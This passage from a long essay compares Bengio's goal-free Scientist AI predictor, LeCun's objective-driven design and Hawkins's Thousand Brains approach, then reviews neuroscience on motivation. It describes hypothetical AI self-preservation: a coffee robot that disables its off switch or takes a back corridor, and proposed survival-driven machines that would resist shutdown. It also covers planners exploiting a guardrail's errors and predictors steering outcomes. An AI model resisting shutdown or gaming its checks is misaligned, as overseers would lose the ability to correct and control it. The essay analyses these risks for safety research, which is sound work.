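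A language model trained on a story about a robot begging to stay switched on learns to write such pleas. Scientist AI would instead be trained on a record that a certain author published the story on a certain date. It would have to explain why the author wrote it, treating the robot's goal as part of the evidence rather than as an example to imitate.

The dataset separates facts from claims. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else counts as a claim and is recorded with its source and date. When the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, for example, the dataset records only that the society said so.

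A predictor trained on such records might learn who says what and nothing more. To prevent this, whenever a record reports that someone claimed x, the system must consider "x is true" as one possible explanation and give it a probability. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, use the example of a company that states that its product is safe. Suppose the predictor starts with a probability of 0.7 that it is. Companies make this claim for 95 per cent of safe products and 80 per cent of unsafe ones, so the statement is weak evidence:

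probability of safe = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.73

If the product then passes a test that 90 per cent of safe products and 10 per cent of unsafe ones pass, the probability that it is safe rises to about 0.96. The predictor reaches this estimate from evidence about the product, without any goal of promoting the company.

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that people disagree about whether some claims, such as moral ones, can be true at all. They reply that everyone can accept a record that someone called torture wrong. They don't promise that the system will find the moral truth, so people still have to decide which outcomes count as harmful.

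Another objection is that outside mathematics and science, almost all the data would be people's claims rather than established facts, so the predictor would get little practice with facts about, say, politics. Bengio and his colleagues answer that it practises whenever it has to judge whether a claim is true, but they treat this as an assumption to test. In his talk, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of the unobserved statements of fact would drift. If "x is true" came to mean "a well-informed person would say x", the predictor would be imitating people again.

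Nobody has a finished method for labelling the data, either. Bengio and colleagues list what a method must achieve but give no algorithm. Facts and claims are hard to separate even in science, since a laboratory's table of measurements is also a claim by the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues label doubtful cases as claims, which is cautious but leaves even fewer facts to learn from.

### Training that ignores consequences

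Forecasts can change what they forecast. Suppose a bank has a 30 per cent chance of a run on its deposits if the published forecast is 30 per cent, but a 95 per cent chance if the published forecast is 95 per cent, because customers panic. With squared error as the score, the expected errors are:

forecast 0.30: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

forecast 0.95: 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475

If engineers trained the predictor on these results, or kept whichever version scored best, they would favour one that causes bank runs, even though they had asked only for accuracy.

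Bengio's answer is *consequence-invariant* training. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and training must not reward it for the effects of its answers, even good effects, whether real, predicted or wanted. Engineers must also choose between saved versions of the model using the fixed data rather than how each version performs in use. The predictor can still forecast what its answers would cause, and engineers can add the real outcomes to the dataset for a later training run.

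A company could find this last rule hard to keep. If it dropped the versions its customers disliked and built the next one to please those customers, it would be selecting by consequences, even if no individual training run did.

In the formal definition, swapping futures that the prior treats as equally likely must not change how training goes. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down one step at a time, partly in response to the published forecast. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. But it can steer the number to 0, since swapping up and down leaves 0 where it is. The definition therefore rules out favouring an outcome over its mirror image, but not all steering.

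In the bank example, forecasts of 30 and 95 per cent would both come true, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. In the 2026 design, separate code chooses by written rules that people can inspect, for instance by preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. In the 2025 proposal, the system instead makes predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

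### Who does the acting

The same separate code, called the scaffold, carries out any actions. It receives a goal, makes a plan and queries the predictor for the probable effects of each step. In Lu and Bengio's example, a scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. A guardrail then compares these estimates with limits that people have set.

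The guardrail compares the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it stays silent. Suppose the probability is 1 in 1,000 if the system stays silent and 2 in 1,000 if it answers. Answering doubles the probability, so a guardrail that allows at most a 50 per cent increase would withhold the answer. This assumes that silence is the safe choice, which is wrong for a system that monitors patients in intensive care.

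In April 2026, Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that his presentations had focused too much on the predictor when people were demanding agents. He also planned to build an agent from the predictor, using code that would query it for the probability that an action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose actions based on those probabilities.

In Russell's example of a robot told to fetch coffee, an honest predictor would report that disabling the robot's off switch makes delivery more likely, but it would not have the goal of delivering the coffee. Code that chose whichever action made delivery more likely would disable the switch, so the safety goal has to prevent that.

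Here Bengio's design has an advantage over LeCun's penalty from the 2019 debate, because that penalty covered only the act its designer had named. With Bengio's predictor, people can describe a harm in ordinary language. One example in the 2026 paper is an action that meaningfully reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system. That description would cover the back corridor as well as the switch.

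The predictor could thus serve as the Judge that Byrnes thought engineers couldn't write, one that understands plans as well as the planner does but has no motives of its own. A capable planner could still find bad plans that such a Judge overrates. When an audience member asked about guardrails, Bengio said that the agents would also need to be designed so that they don't exploit the predictor's errors.

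Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm good enough to withstand this kind of search would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say theirs doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. That is reasonable for a predictor that answers questions, but gaps in the definition would matter much more in an agent that makes thousands of plans.

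### What the safety theorem bounds

Even if training never rewards harmful effects, it might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. Their theorem is about the probability of ending up with one:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The predictors that random settings could produce before training can be grouped by roughly how far their answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

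The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. The case for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users to seriously harm them all. If 1 per cent of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

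They offer this number only as an illustration, because errors needn't be independent. A single bad rule, such as treating slow changes in mood as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 100 had that rule, R would be at least 0.01. Bengio and colleagues expect such a systematic mistake to conflict with other things the predictor has to get right, so that training would penalise it. This is plausible for a crude mistake but less so for a subtle one.

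For C, they argue that nothing in training should favour the dangerous predictors, since training gives no signal about consequences. Bengio's talk used Go to illustrate how rare dangerous predictors should be. If only one move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 moves, random play wins with probability 10^−200. But a program that learns only to predict experts' moves plays Go quite well, although nobody rewarded it for winning. A predictor that accurately models liars and schemers must likewise learn the patterns in what they do. Recording text as claims should keep those patterns in its descriptions of other people and out of its own answers, but C could be large if the labelling fails.

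Nobody can yet compute either number. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but they couldn't show that R is small just by failing to find any.

The wider argument also depends on the posterior itself being safe behind the guardrail, which isn't guaranteed even if each answer is safe. If 1,000 answers each raised the odds of a harm by 1 per cent, and the effects multiplied, the odds would rise more than 20,000-fold. "Dangerous" here covers only harms that could be foreseen from the evidence in the dataset.

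People who doubt that C is small can still rely on a simpler result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind its guardrail, the predictor eventually will be too. More computing power should therefore make Scientist AI safer, whereas Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current systems become more prone to deception with more of it. The simpler result doesn't guarantee safety before the predictor gets close to the posterior, which is why they wanted the theorem.

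The theorem covers only harm from the predictor's own misalignment. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, malicious training data, groups of interacting predictors, or people who misuse an honest predictor. Bengio told Wiblin that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent that loss of control.

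### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

Omohundro and Bostrom might object that accuracy is itself a goal, and that a predictor could become more accurate by acquiring computers and data. Bengio and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that the predictor's training score depends only on a fixed dataset, so influencing the future wouldn't improve it.

The reply is convincing about what the training rewards. But a trained system need not pursue what its training measures, as Turner said about reward, and a network might develop some other goal that no one rewarded. Bengio and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that such a goal would appear either in the predictor's explanations or in coordinated errors, which brings the argument back to C and R.

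The explanations may not include everything the network has learned. Alignment researchers call the problem of extracting this hidden knowledge *eliciting latent knowledge*, the "ELK" in the title of Bengio's talk. He doesn't claim to solve it. The predictor might answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out, but he argues that with enough data and computing, its confident answers would be reliable. He thinks this is enough for safety, because a guardrail can treat "unknown" as a reason to stop. However, "enough data and computing" describes a limit, and people will have to decide whether to trust the predictor long before it reaches that limit.

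The paper also addresses the objection that a competitive AI must run experiments, search for information and use tools. It proposes that the scaffold do these things and pass the results to the predictor as evidence. If engineers trained the predictor itself through such interaction, the safety argument would no longer apply.

### LeCun's cost module

LeCun's design also starts with a world model, but it adds the parts that Bengio leaves out. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, an "actor" proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts the result of each, and a *cost module* scores those results. The system then carries out the sequence with the lowest cost.

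The cost module has two parts. Engineers write the first, the intrinsic cost, and learning can't change it. It serves the same function as pain, hunger and other drives, and LeCun suggests it could also make a machine curious or pleased by the joy of people nearby. The second part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so the system doesn't have to simulate the distant future every time it plans.

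By 2024, LeCun was calling this approach objective-driven AI. In his slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he describes human and animal behaviour as driven by objectives, and gives "drives" in brackets as another word for objectives. In a later talk in Paris, transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he said that AI needs world models, memory and the ability to plan "so as to fulfill an objective".

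The intrinsic cost is the kind of rule that Byrnes expected engineers to have trouble writing for the Judge, and the critic does a similar job to the Judge's stored marks. In a 2023 critique of LeCun's paper, Byrnes accepted that the design might lead to controllable and kind machines, but only if someone solved the hard technical problem of what to put in the intrinsic cost, which LeCun had left open. LeCun had offered brief suggestions and no code. Byrnes argued that a machine built on those suggestions would probably be indifferent to human welfare and motivated to escape control.

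A machine with the suggested drive to see joy in the people around it could satisfy that drive by telling good jokes or handing out drugs, and it would choose drugs if they worked more reliably. Adding a second objective that penalizes drugging people would fix that case but leave others, as with the coffee robot.

LeCun's design makes a machine's reasons for acting easier to find than in a network trained only by reward. The machine chooses an action because it predicts a result that scores well on its objectives, so an engineer who could read the prediction would know what the machine was trying to do. That is a real benefit, although nobody can be sure of reading a powerful world model correctly.

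### The exchange of February 2026

The disagreement became public around the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, where Bengio argued that AI systems should make predictions without any goal. LeCun, by then executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, also attended, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*. He replied in a post, which the blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces.

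LeCun wrote that he completely disagreed, because no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but he thought this was because they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans" whose text they learned from. He therefore recommended the "exact opposite" of what Bengio did. He wanted designers to give AI systems goals and guardrails, and to build them so that they can do nothing except pursue the goals within the guardrails.

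Much of the disagreement about usefulness comes from the word "objective". Scientist AI has a training objective, which is to match the posterior, and it gets a task whenever someone asks a question. If either counts as an objective, Bengio can agree with LeCun. If an objective must be an outcome the system tries to bring about, LeCun's claim is too strong, because a weather forecasting model is useful without trying to bring about any weather.

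Bengio's comments to Wiblin two months later brought his position even closer to LeCun's. He still wanted a predictor without goals, but he now planned to build an agent around it that would pursue a user's goal under a safety condition. That sounds a lot like LeCun's goals and guardrails. Both also distrust language models because these models imitate people. Bengio wants to change how the model learns from human text, while LeCun wants explicit objectives to control what the machine does.

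The main remaining difference between the proposals is what has to be trustworthy. In LeCun's, it is both the world model and the choice of guardrails. He says that his systems must obey their guardrails by construction, but a planner can check a plan only against its own predictions. If the world model wrongly predicts that a plan is harmless, the plan will pass the check and still cause harm. Building a system to obey its guardrails also doesn't ensure that they are the right ones. A coffee robot forbidden to touch its off switch can still take the back corridor to avoid being switched off.

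LeCun's design therefore needs an honest predictor, and Bengio has gone further than LeCun in explaining how to build one. Bengio's agent also needs the goals and safety conditions that LeCun insists on, and neither researcher has shown how to write them well enough.

### Back to the map

Hawkins's machines are closer to LeCun's design than to Bengio's predictor. He wants construction robots that have a world model, motivations given by their designers and built-in safeguards, and he would presumably accept calling those motivations objectives. Like Bengio, he believes the world model itself can be free of goals. Hawkins thinks this follows from what the neocortex is, while Bengio thinks the model has to be trained to be that way.

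Bengio's conditions are a problem for Hawkins, who thinks the neocortex learns by moving the senses around and correcting its predictions. Bengio rules out that kind of two-way interaction with the world during training. If prediction errors also guide a machine's movements, the machine could reduce those errors by learning more about the things around it or by avoiding anything surprising. It might even tidy its surroundings until nothing surprising was left. It would then have a mild goal that affects the world, without any counterpart to the old brain.

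Hawkins could avoid this by training his artificial neocortex on recordings of someone else's movements. But it would then have no control over where it looked or what it touched. In his theory, that control is a large part of how a brain learns what things are.

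## Does thinking survive the loss of motivation in brains?

Hawkins's argument requires that the part of the brain that models the world can keep working without the parts that supply motives. Nobody could ethically test this on healthy people, but strokes, poisoning and cardiac arrest have taken away a few patients' motivation while sparing much of their ability to think. Conversely, animal experiments have shown that motives can survive the loss of the cortex.

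### Patients who answer but never ask

*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. Then small strokes damaged the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of his brain, and within weeks he had lost interest in everything. He would sit motionless and silent in front of his neurologist until the neurologist asked him a question, then give a short, sensible answer. If asked what he had been thinking about in the meantime, he said "no thought at all". He ate only "by principle". He remained like this for more than seven years and never seemed bored, anxious or depressed.

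Neurologists call the condition athymhormia or auto-activation deficit. Another of Habib's patients, a retired police officer with similar damage, never asked for food, even after going more than a day without it. He ate dishes he had always disliked with as much apparent satisfaction as those he liked. A Paris group led by the neurologist Laplane had already seen the same inertia in two people with damage to the globus pallidus, another part of the basal ganglia. One had been stung by a wasp and the other had carbon monoxide poisoning. Doctors in Marseille described a 19-year-old woman who got badly sunburnt on a beach because she stayed where she was after the shade of her umbrella had moved.

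These patients look like good evidence for Hawkins, because they kept their knowledge but lost the wish to use it. The professor's memory was intact and his intellectual level still high. He resembled Hole's tool AI, which waits for questions and answers them.

But he did very badly on the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to work out which rule applies from being told "right" or "wrong". The professor still hadn't found the first rule after 50 attempts. Most of the other tests used questions with definite answers, but this one required him to think of possibilities and try them out, which is closer to thinking outside a clinic.

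The professor may have failed for a different reason, because the caudate nucleus also belongs to circuits for planning. In *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, Levy and Dubois (2006) distinguish three kinds of apathy. Some patients can't connect emotions to behaviour, some can't work out a plan, and the most severely affected can't start thoughts or actions on their own but respond fairly well to prompts. Levy and Dubois link trouble with planning partly to the upper caudate, and the severe form mostly to damage to the globus pallidus on both sides of the brain, so the professor's injury could have impaired his planning as well as his motivation.

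A patient known as LD shows the two coming apart. He was a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose heart stopped after a heroin overdose, and who woke from a coma with no initiative and a feeling of complete mental emptiness. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed him for three years. Between the 15th month and the 36th, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75 per cent. He began choosing films and going shopping without anyone telling him to. His thinking changed much less:

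| Test | Typical score | Month 15 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (abstract puzzles) | 100 ± 15 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal intelligence | 100 ± 15 | 79 | 84 |
| Words recalled unaided | 39 ± 5 | 15 | 13 |
| Words recalled unaided or with hints | 46 ± 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Card-sorting rules found | 5 ± 1 | 2 | 3 |

LD solved abstract puzzles at an average level while he had almost no drive, and getting his drive back didn't repair his planning. Hints greatly improved his memory scores, much as questions helped the professor, but he needed them just as much after his drive returned. Lack of motivation therefore can't have been the main cause of his memory problems.

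Riveros and colleagues cite a patient with damage to the lower globus pallidus who lost drive without losing the ability to plan, and one with damage to the upper part who had the opposite problem. These cases are decent evidence that drive and planning depend on different circuits, but there are very few of them, and LD's whole brain had been short of oxygen. Damage in these places also doesn't reliably remove drive. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* reports a marked loss of initiative in 28 per cent of patients with caudate damage and 10 per cent of those with damage to the neighbouring putamen and globus pallidus.

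The cases also fit poorly with Hawkins's division between the neocortex and the "old brain". The circuits for planning and drive both pass through the cortex and the basal ganglia, so the boundary between planning and drive runs through the old brain rather than between it and the neocortex.

### Money that no longer moves the hand

These patients do have values. *Disconnecting force from money* compared 13 people with auto-activation deficit to 13 with Parkinson's disease who were off their medication. In one task, they squeezed a handgrip as hard as the experimenter told them to. In the other, they could win different sums of money, and squeezing harder won them more. The two groups followed instructions equally well. But the patients with Parkinson's squeezed harder for larger sums, and those with auto-activation deficit did not.

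The researchers also measured sweating, a sign of emotional response, and found that the two groups reacted similarly to the money. The patients' brains still registered that more was at stake, but this no longer affected what they did with their hands. Their hypothalamus and brainstem were presumably still working too. So the condition shows what happens when values no longer influence action, whereas Hawkins's artificial neocortex would have no values at all.

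A patient called KD had strokes in the globus pallidus at about 41. His IQ was normal, but he lost his job and then couldn't motivate himself to claim unemployment benefit. In *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013) gave him a game in which he had to look at a target when a traffic light turned green. The sooner he looked, the more he won, but looking before green cost him 10 pence. Since an eye movement takes about a fifth of a second to prepare, he had to anticipate the green light and risk the fine to win large sums.

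Nineteen healthy men looked early on 42 per cent of trials, and did so more often with practice. KD looked early on 8 per cent and showed no sign of learning over 500 trials. He then took a single dose of levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine. Over a session an hour later, the share of trials on which he looked early rose from 14 to 43 per cent. Six of the healthy men also played again after an hour, without the drug, and their results hardly changed.

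This result comes from one patient, and the same drug did nothing for LD. But it is a reason to interpret test scores cautiously. KD seemed unable to learn the game on the first day, yet he learned it that same day when given more dopamine. The drug either made him care about the money or restored his ability to learn from winning it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because players could learn when to look only from the rewards they received.

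### Knowledge acquired before the damage

All these patients had grown up with working drives. The professor had spent decades learning his subject with unusual enthusiasm, and he kept that knowledge after his strokes. His case shows that an adult can use knowledge without much motivation, but not that a brain without motivation could have acquired it. An engineer who trains an artificial neocortex from scratch without drives needs evidence that this kind of learning is possible.

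The ideal test would be a brain that had never had motives. The nearest thing is a mouse that cannot make dopamine. Zhou and Palmiter (1995) produced such mice by disabling a gene, as they describe in *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*. The mice seemed normal at birth but became inactive and stopped feeding within a few weeks. A few minutes after an injection of levodopa, they were eating more than ordinary mice. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* reports that the mice could keep feeding and stay alive with a tenth of the normal dopamine level in the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that includes the caudate.

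Untreated mice without dopamine starve even with food nearby, but they can still swallow food placed in their mouths, and they clearly prefer sugar water to plain. Many researchers conclude that the mice like food but don't want it. *Dopamine, behavior, and addiction* suggests instead that the mice have the reflexes for eating but never learn to look for food. The first interpretation implies that dopamine supplies motivation without affecting the animal's knowledge of how to get food, while the second implies that the animal needs dopamine to acquire that knowledge.

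*Dopamine in the Brain* summarises an experiment in which Robinson and colleagues tried to settle this with a T-shaped maze that had food in one arm. They gave the mice caffeine, which got them moving without restoring their dopamine. The mice seemed to learn nothing, but on a later day, after a dose of levodopa, they showed that they knew where the food was. They had learned its location without dopamine, and needed dopamine only to go and get the food.

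This is the best biological evidence that a brain can acquire knowledge without its usual mechanism for wanting, but it falls short of what Hawkins's argument requires. Levodopa had kept the mice alive until then, so they had experience of seeking food, and they still liked eating it. Caffeine must also have replaced something that dopamine normally provides, and nobody knows what.

Other results conflict with this. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes mice whose dopamine neurons couldn't fire in bursts, so they responded weakly to signs of reward. The mice were poor at learning mazes and levers, and the researchers could distinguish this from trouble carrying out the tasks. A lack of dopamine may not even abolish wanting. In *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, mice that had gone 72 hours without levodopa still started to eat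 about as often as normal mice, though they ate less. The researchers fed them a soft gel because the mice have difficulty with hard pellets, so clumsiness may explain some of the starvation that others have attributed to lack of desire.

### Motives without a cortex

Rats that have lost nearly all their neocortex still feed, groom, swim, fight and mate, though *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* notes that they often do so at the wrong time or in the wrong place. *Affect before diagnosis* describes a class in which Jaak Panksepp, whose list of basic emotions Hole relied on, asked 16 graduate students to watch pairs of rats for half an hour. One rat in each pair had lost its cortex at three days old. Twelve students mistook that rat for the intact one, mostly because it seemed more engaged and more eager to explore.

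Something similar is true of people. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* cites Bjorn Merker's observations of children born without a cerebral cortex, who smile, laugh, fuss and cry when one would expect them to. Cats without a cortex become enraged at the slightest provocation, which supports Hole's point that the neocortex restrains emotions but doesn't start them.

This evidence that motives can exist without a cortex supports Hawkins's view of where basic motives come from, but it doesn't show that a cortex can work without motives, as his machine would have to. An experiment on rats also makes the cortex look less special as a learner. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* recounts how David Oakley removed 98.8 per cent of the neocortex from a group of rats and trained them to choose between two doors for food. They needed no more trials than normal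 rats to complete the preliminary training. If the "old brain" can learn tasks like this by itself, modelling and motivation overlap there as well.

### Normal intelligence and ruinous choices

Antonio Damasio's best-known patients, whom Hole cited, had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. They had average intelligence and memory but made decisions that harmed their long-term interests.

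Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reproduced the problem in the laboratory with the Iowa Gambling Task. A player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks in any order. Each card from decks A and B wins $100, and each card from C and D wins $50, but some cards also carry a loss. Over ten cards, the totals are:

decks A and B: $1,000 − $1,250 = −$250

decks C and D: $500 − $250 = +$250

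Healthy players gradually moved to C and D, while the patients kept choosing A and B. According to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, the patients had skin responses when they won or lost, but didn't develop the response that healthy players showed just before drawing from a bad deck. Damasio concluded that bodily reactions learned from experience mark options as good or bad and steer people away from the bad ones, often before they can say why. He called this the somatic marker hypothesis.

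Critics have another explanation, based on the order of the cards. In the payoffs listed in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, the first eight cards of deck B win $800 without a loss, and the ninth costs $1,250. A player who has sensibly come to prefer deck B must then change their mind. People with ventromedial damage are often bad at this kind of switch, known as reversal learning. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* notes that this could account for their losses even if no bodily signal is missing.

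That explanation probably doesn't cover every patient. *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes* tested reversals in a game with fixed rewards and found no significant difference between its patients as a group and people without the damage. But two of the patients scored only 200 and −100 points, while healthy players averaged about 2,000. Each of the two managed only one reversal, while the other patients averaged nearly five. The results of early studies with few patients could easily have depended on one or two people like these.

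On either explanation, the evidence from these patients only partly supports Hawkins. Their normal IQ suggests that much reasoning survives when emotion no longer guides choice. But a machine that could do very well on an intelligence test and not manage a budget would be poorly suited to running a construction site on Mars.

The anatomy is also a problem for Hawkins, because the damaged area is part of the cortex. Other evidence confirms that cortex handles value. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices and recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Some neurons fired in proportion to how much the monkey valued the juice on offer, whichever juice it was. Hawkins can reply that these neurons learned their values from signals lower in the brain, as Byrnes also thinks. That is plausible, but then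 an engineer who copied the whole neocortex would copy an area whose normal functions include learning what things are worth.

Dopamine, which helps an animal want things, also helps it keep things in mind. In 1979, Thomas Brozoski and colleagues removed most of the dopamine from part of the prefrontal cortex of rhesus monkeys. The monkeys then had trouble remembering for a few seconds which side to choose next, almost as much as if they had lost that piece of cortex. Drugs that restored dopamine's effects helped. This overlap matters less for building a machine, since a computer can hold a number in memory without dopamine or anything like it. One chemical often evolves to do several jobs, but a machine needn't combine them.

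### What is left of the "old brain"

Hawkins's division between old and new brain resembles the neuroscientist Paul MacLean's theory of the *triune brain*. MacLean thought the human brain has a reptilian core for instinct, a layer from early mammals for emotion, and a recent layer for thought, and he compared them to "three interconnected biological computers". *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* calls the theory outdated and inaccurate. *Art therapy and neuroscience* explains that reptiles have their own versions of the emotional layer and the neocortex, which differ in size and proportion, whereas the theory implies that they have neither.

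Birds have a pallium, the related region that Byrnes mentions, instead of a neocortex. New Caledonian crows still make tools, so tissue other than the neocortex can support intelligence.

Hawkins's argument doesn't depend on this history. A circuit that learns a model could be separate from one that supplies hunger whether the learning circuit is two million or five hundred million years old. His claim that innate motives come largely from the hypothalamus and brainstem also holds, and the rats without a cortex support it. But he loses a simple rule for engineers, because the age of a brain structure doesn't show whether it contributes to motives or to knowledge.

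The neuroscientist Paul Cisek makes a more radical criticism. In his account, which he calls phylogenetic refinement, the earliest nervous systems were control loops that kept an animal in a good state by acting on its surroundings, for example by moving it towards food. Evolution then extended these loops and divided them into more specialised ones. Cisek thinks psychologists' categories of perception, thought and action fit the brain badly, because it never had a separate system for building a neutral picture of the world. *Five Breakthroughs*, a history of brain evolution that draws on his work, likewise pairs new brain structures with the behaviours they made possible.

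If Cisek is right, the brain has no ready-made, goal-free modelling organ to copy, and any circuits an engineer copied would have evolved to serve action. Still, a part can be useful outside the system it evolved in. Hawkins wants to borrow a learning procedure, and whether that procedure works on its own depends more on what it does than on how it evolved.

### Feeling as the source of thought

Researchers in affective neuroscience, the study of emotion in the brain, accept most of the evidence that motives begin below the cortex, but some draw nearly the opposite conclusion from Hawkins's. Damasio and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms think that the cortex serves a body that has to stay alive, and that an animal knows from its feelings how well it is managing to do so.

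A body has to keep its temperature, water, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits. Reflexes handle most of this. But an animal that is thirsty, tired and frightened can't meet all its needs at once, and it may be in a situation its reflexes can't handle. In *The Hidden Spring* (2021), Solms argues that feelings solve this problem by letting the animal sense which need matters most at that moment and whether its latest attempt is making things better or worse. It can then change course even in situations it didn't evolve to handle. He places the source of feelings in the upper brainstem. On this view, an intelligence without feelings would have no way to judge its own performance in a new situation.

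Solms also has evidence about imagination without drive. He studied patients who said they had stopped dreaming after damage deep in the middle of both frontal lobes, and found that they had also become inert and apathetic. *Dream to Predict?* points out that they may have kept dreaming but lost the ability to remember it. But LD's history fits Solms's idea, since he reported dreaming again when his drive returned, and so does the professor's empty mind. A dream is something like a world model running without anyone querying it, and these cases suggest that in people it runs because of drives.

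Hawkins could accept all this and say that a world model that runs only on request is what he has in mind. Solms's claim about novelty is harder for him to answer. A patient who answers a neurologist's questions relies on the neurologist to decide what is worth thinking about. In the card-sorting test, the professor had to find out for himself what worked, and Solms would expect him to fail, as he did.

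### Preferences in the same equation as beliefs

The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who has worked with Solms, gives this view a mathematical form called *active inference*. In this theory, a brain tries to avoid surprising sensations, either by changing its beliefs to fit what it senses or by acting so that it senses what it expected. The theory treats preferences as expectations. A healthy animal "expects" to be fed and warm, so hunger is a surprise that it acts to remove.

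The animal chooses between plans by a score with two terms:

score of a plan = information it should bring + average log-probability of its results under the animal's preferences

(Friston's papers use the negative of this score, *expected free energy*, which the brain minimises.)

Suppose an animal's preferences give being fed a probability of 0.9 and going hungry 0.1. One plan, returning to a familiar bush, leads to food 80 per cent of the time. Another, exploring a new valley, does so 30 per cent of the time. With natural logarithms, the second term is:

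familiar bush: 0.8 × ln 0.9 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.54

new valley: 0.3 × ln 0.9 + 0.7 × ln 0.1 ≈ −1.64

The animal will explore only if it expects the valley to provide at least 1.10 more units of information than the bush, which is the amount it would gain by learning which of three equally likely possibilities is true. The theory therefore weighs curiosity against hunger in a single sum and needs no separate module for motives.

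An early objection to Friston's theory was that anything trying to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there. Friston replies that a dark room soon becomes surprising to an animal that expects to eat. His reply depends on preferences that evolution supplied, so his followers tend to regard drives as part of what makes a mind work.

But the equation's two terms are easier to separate than this suggests. The programmer enters the system's preferences as a list of numbers, separate from its beliefs about how the world works, and can make them all equal. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, both plans get about −0.69 on the second term, and the system picks whichever teaches it more. It would leave the dark room to explore, and once it had nothing left to learn, it would have no reason to choose one action over another. Active inference therefore allows a machine with no hunger, fear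 or wish to survive, but not one that acts with no motive at all, because the wish for information remains, as it did in Hole's tool. A system that only updated its beliefs and never chose an action, like Bengio's predictor, would need neither term.

If intelligence depends on drives, the kind of machine Hawkins describes, one without drives, might be safe but never become generally intelligent. Engineers who wanted general intelligence might then have to give machines needs of their own, as some researchers already recommend. In 2019, Kingson Man and Damasio proposed robots with soft, easily damaged bodies that would have to keep themselves in working order, and Solms has proposed building an artificial agent whose basic purpose is to go on existing. Such a machine would want to survive for its own sake, so unlike Russell's coffee robot, it would have a reason to resist being switched off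 even when it had no task to finish.

The patients' cases give some reason to doubt such a stark conclusion. Without drive, LD and the professor stopped thinking on their own, but they could still reason when someone prompted them. A machine could get its prompts from its users, or from a simple program that repeatedly prompted it to choose its next step. The program wouldn't have to feel anything, though someone would have to decide what it should prompt the machine to do.

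## Can prediction alone make a machine capable?

The patients' cases can't show whether a system that only models the world could become capable, but machines offer a more direct test. Hawkins's colleagues have built a machine based on his theory, and engineers first train large language models only to predict.

### A machine that looks for the handle

The Thousand Brains Project, a research group that includes Hawkins, named its first machine Monty after Vernon Mountcastle. The group's white paper, *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), describes Monty as a "sensorimotor agent". Even this machine does more than store a map for someone else to use, because it has to move its sensors to learn anything.

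Monty consists of sensor modules, learning modules and a motor system. A learning module is a software version of a cortical column and learns objects in the same way, one small patch at a time. When it later encounters an object, it keeps a list of hypotheses about what the object is, which way it is turned and where the sensor is on it. After each movement, hypotheses that predicted the new input gain points. A hypothesis loses points for a mismatch in shape but not in colour.

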